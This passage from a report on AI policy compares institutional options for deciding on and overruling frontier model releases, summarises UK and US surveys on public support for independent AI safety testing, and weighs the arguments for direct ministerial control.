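| House bill to codify the US institute | The director defines which models count; companies still judge acceptable risk | The institute, by agreement with developers | The commerce secretary controls the institute; Congress can change the law |
| Evaluation clearinghouse | Whoever writes the standards that auditors apply | Accredited private auditors | The federal clearinghouse can discipline auditors but not stop a release |
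| Threshold in law | The legislature | An agency, auditors or the developer | The legislature, by amending the law; courts |
| "Kill switch" bill | The government of the day | Mainly officials and their advisers | The President; courts; Congress, by law |
| Duty to publish | Nobody in advance; readers judge the results | The institute | A minister who gives written reasons for delay |
| Citizens' assembly | Randomly chosen citizens, as advisers | Experts who give evidence | Ministers or the legislature |

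### Whom do people want to decide?

Surveys find strong support for public oversight of AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents in late 2024 for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). In that survey, 88% said it was important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm to the public. The question grouped ministers with regulators, so it doesn't show which of them people would trust with the decision.

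In an earlier survey of 4,010 British adults in 2022, the same organisations listed the choices separately. When asked who should be most responsible for ensuring that AI is used safely, 41% of respondents chose an independent regulator, the most common answer.

Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project surveyed 3,128 American adults in spring 2025, and 72% said independent experts should conduct safety tests of AI. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and found that 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

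All these surveys predate the White House's interventions of 2026. They suggest that people want independent testing and do not want to leave safety to companies, but few respondents had to consider a hard case. Someone may favour an independent regulator and still be angry when it withdraws a tool they use at work. Pollsters could learn more by describing a useful but risky model and asking whether a minister, a regulator or the developer should have the final say on it.

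### The case for direct ministerial control

A minister can weigh things a tester never sees, such as an intelligence report about a foreign attacker or a hospital's need for a new tool. A minister can also act at once and take responsibility for the whole result. The U.S. Supreme Court made the constitutional version of this argument in *Slaughter*, quoting an earlier judgment: "The diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability." If five bodies share responsibility for releasing a dangerous model, each can blame the others.

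The majority also doubted that insulating agencies from the President removes politics, arguing that such agencies often become more dependent on Congress. Justice Gorsuch went further in a concurring opinion. *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, published by the Pacific Legal Foundation, a group that campaigns against agency power, quotes him as saying that the idea of neutral technical experts guiding the nation soon looked "quaint". The way testers choose their baselines and confidence levels gives this view some support.

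Experts can have more influence when they are close to ministers. Transformer judges that the UK AISI has more influence across government than its American counterpart, although neither can regulate, and cites the UK staff's links with the Prime Minister and the security agencies. Ministers might not read an independent institute's reports, even if they are excellent.

These arguments are strong for judging risk and deciding on releases, because those are choices about values and someone who can be removed from office should make them. They are much weaker for measurement. Voters in a general election are also deciding about taxes, hospitals and wars, and few will change their vote over one AI model. Most of the pressure on a minister therefore comes between elections, from legislators, journalists and rival experts, who need reliable test results to apply it. A minister who believes that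 a model is worth its risks can still say so when those results are public, as a German economics minister does when allowing a merger that the Cartel Office has forbidden.
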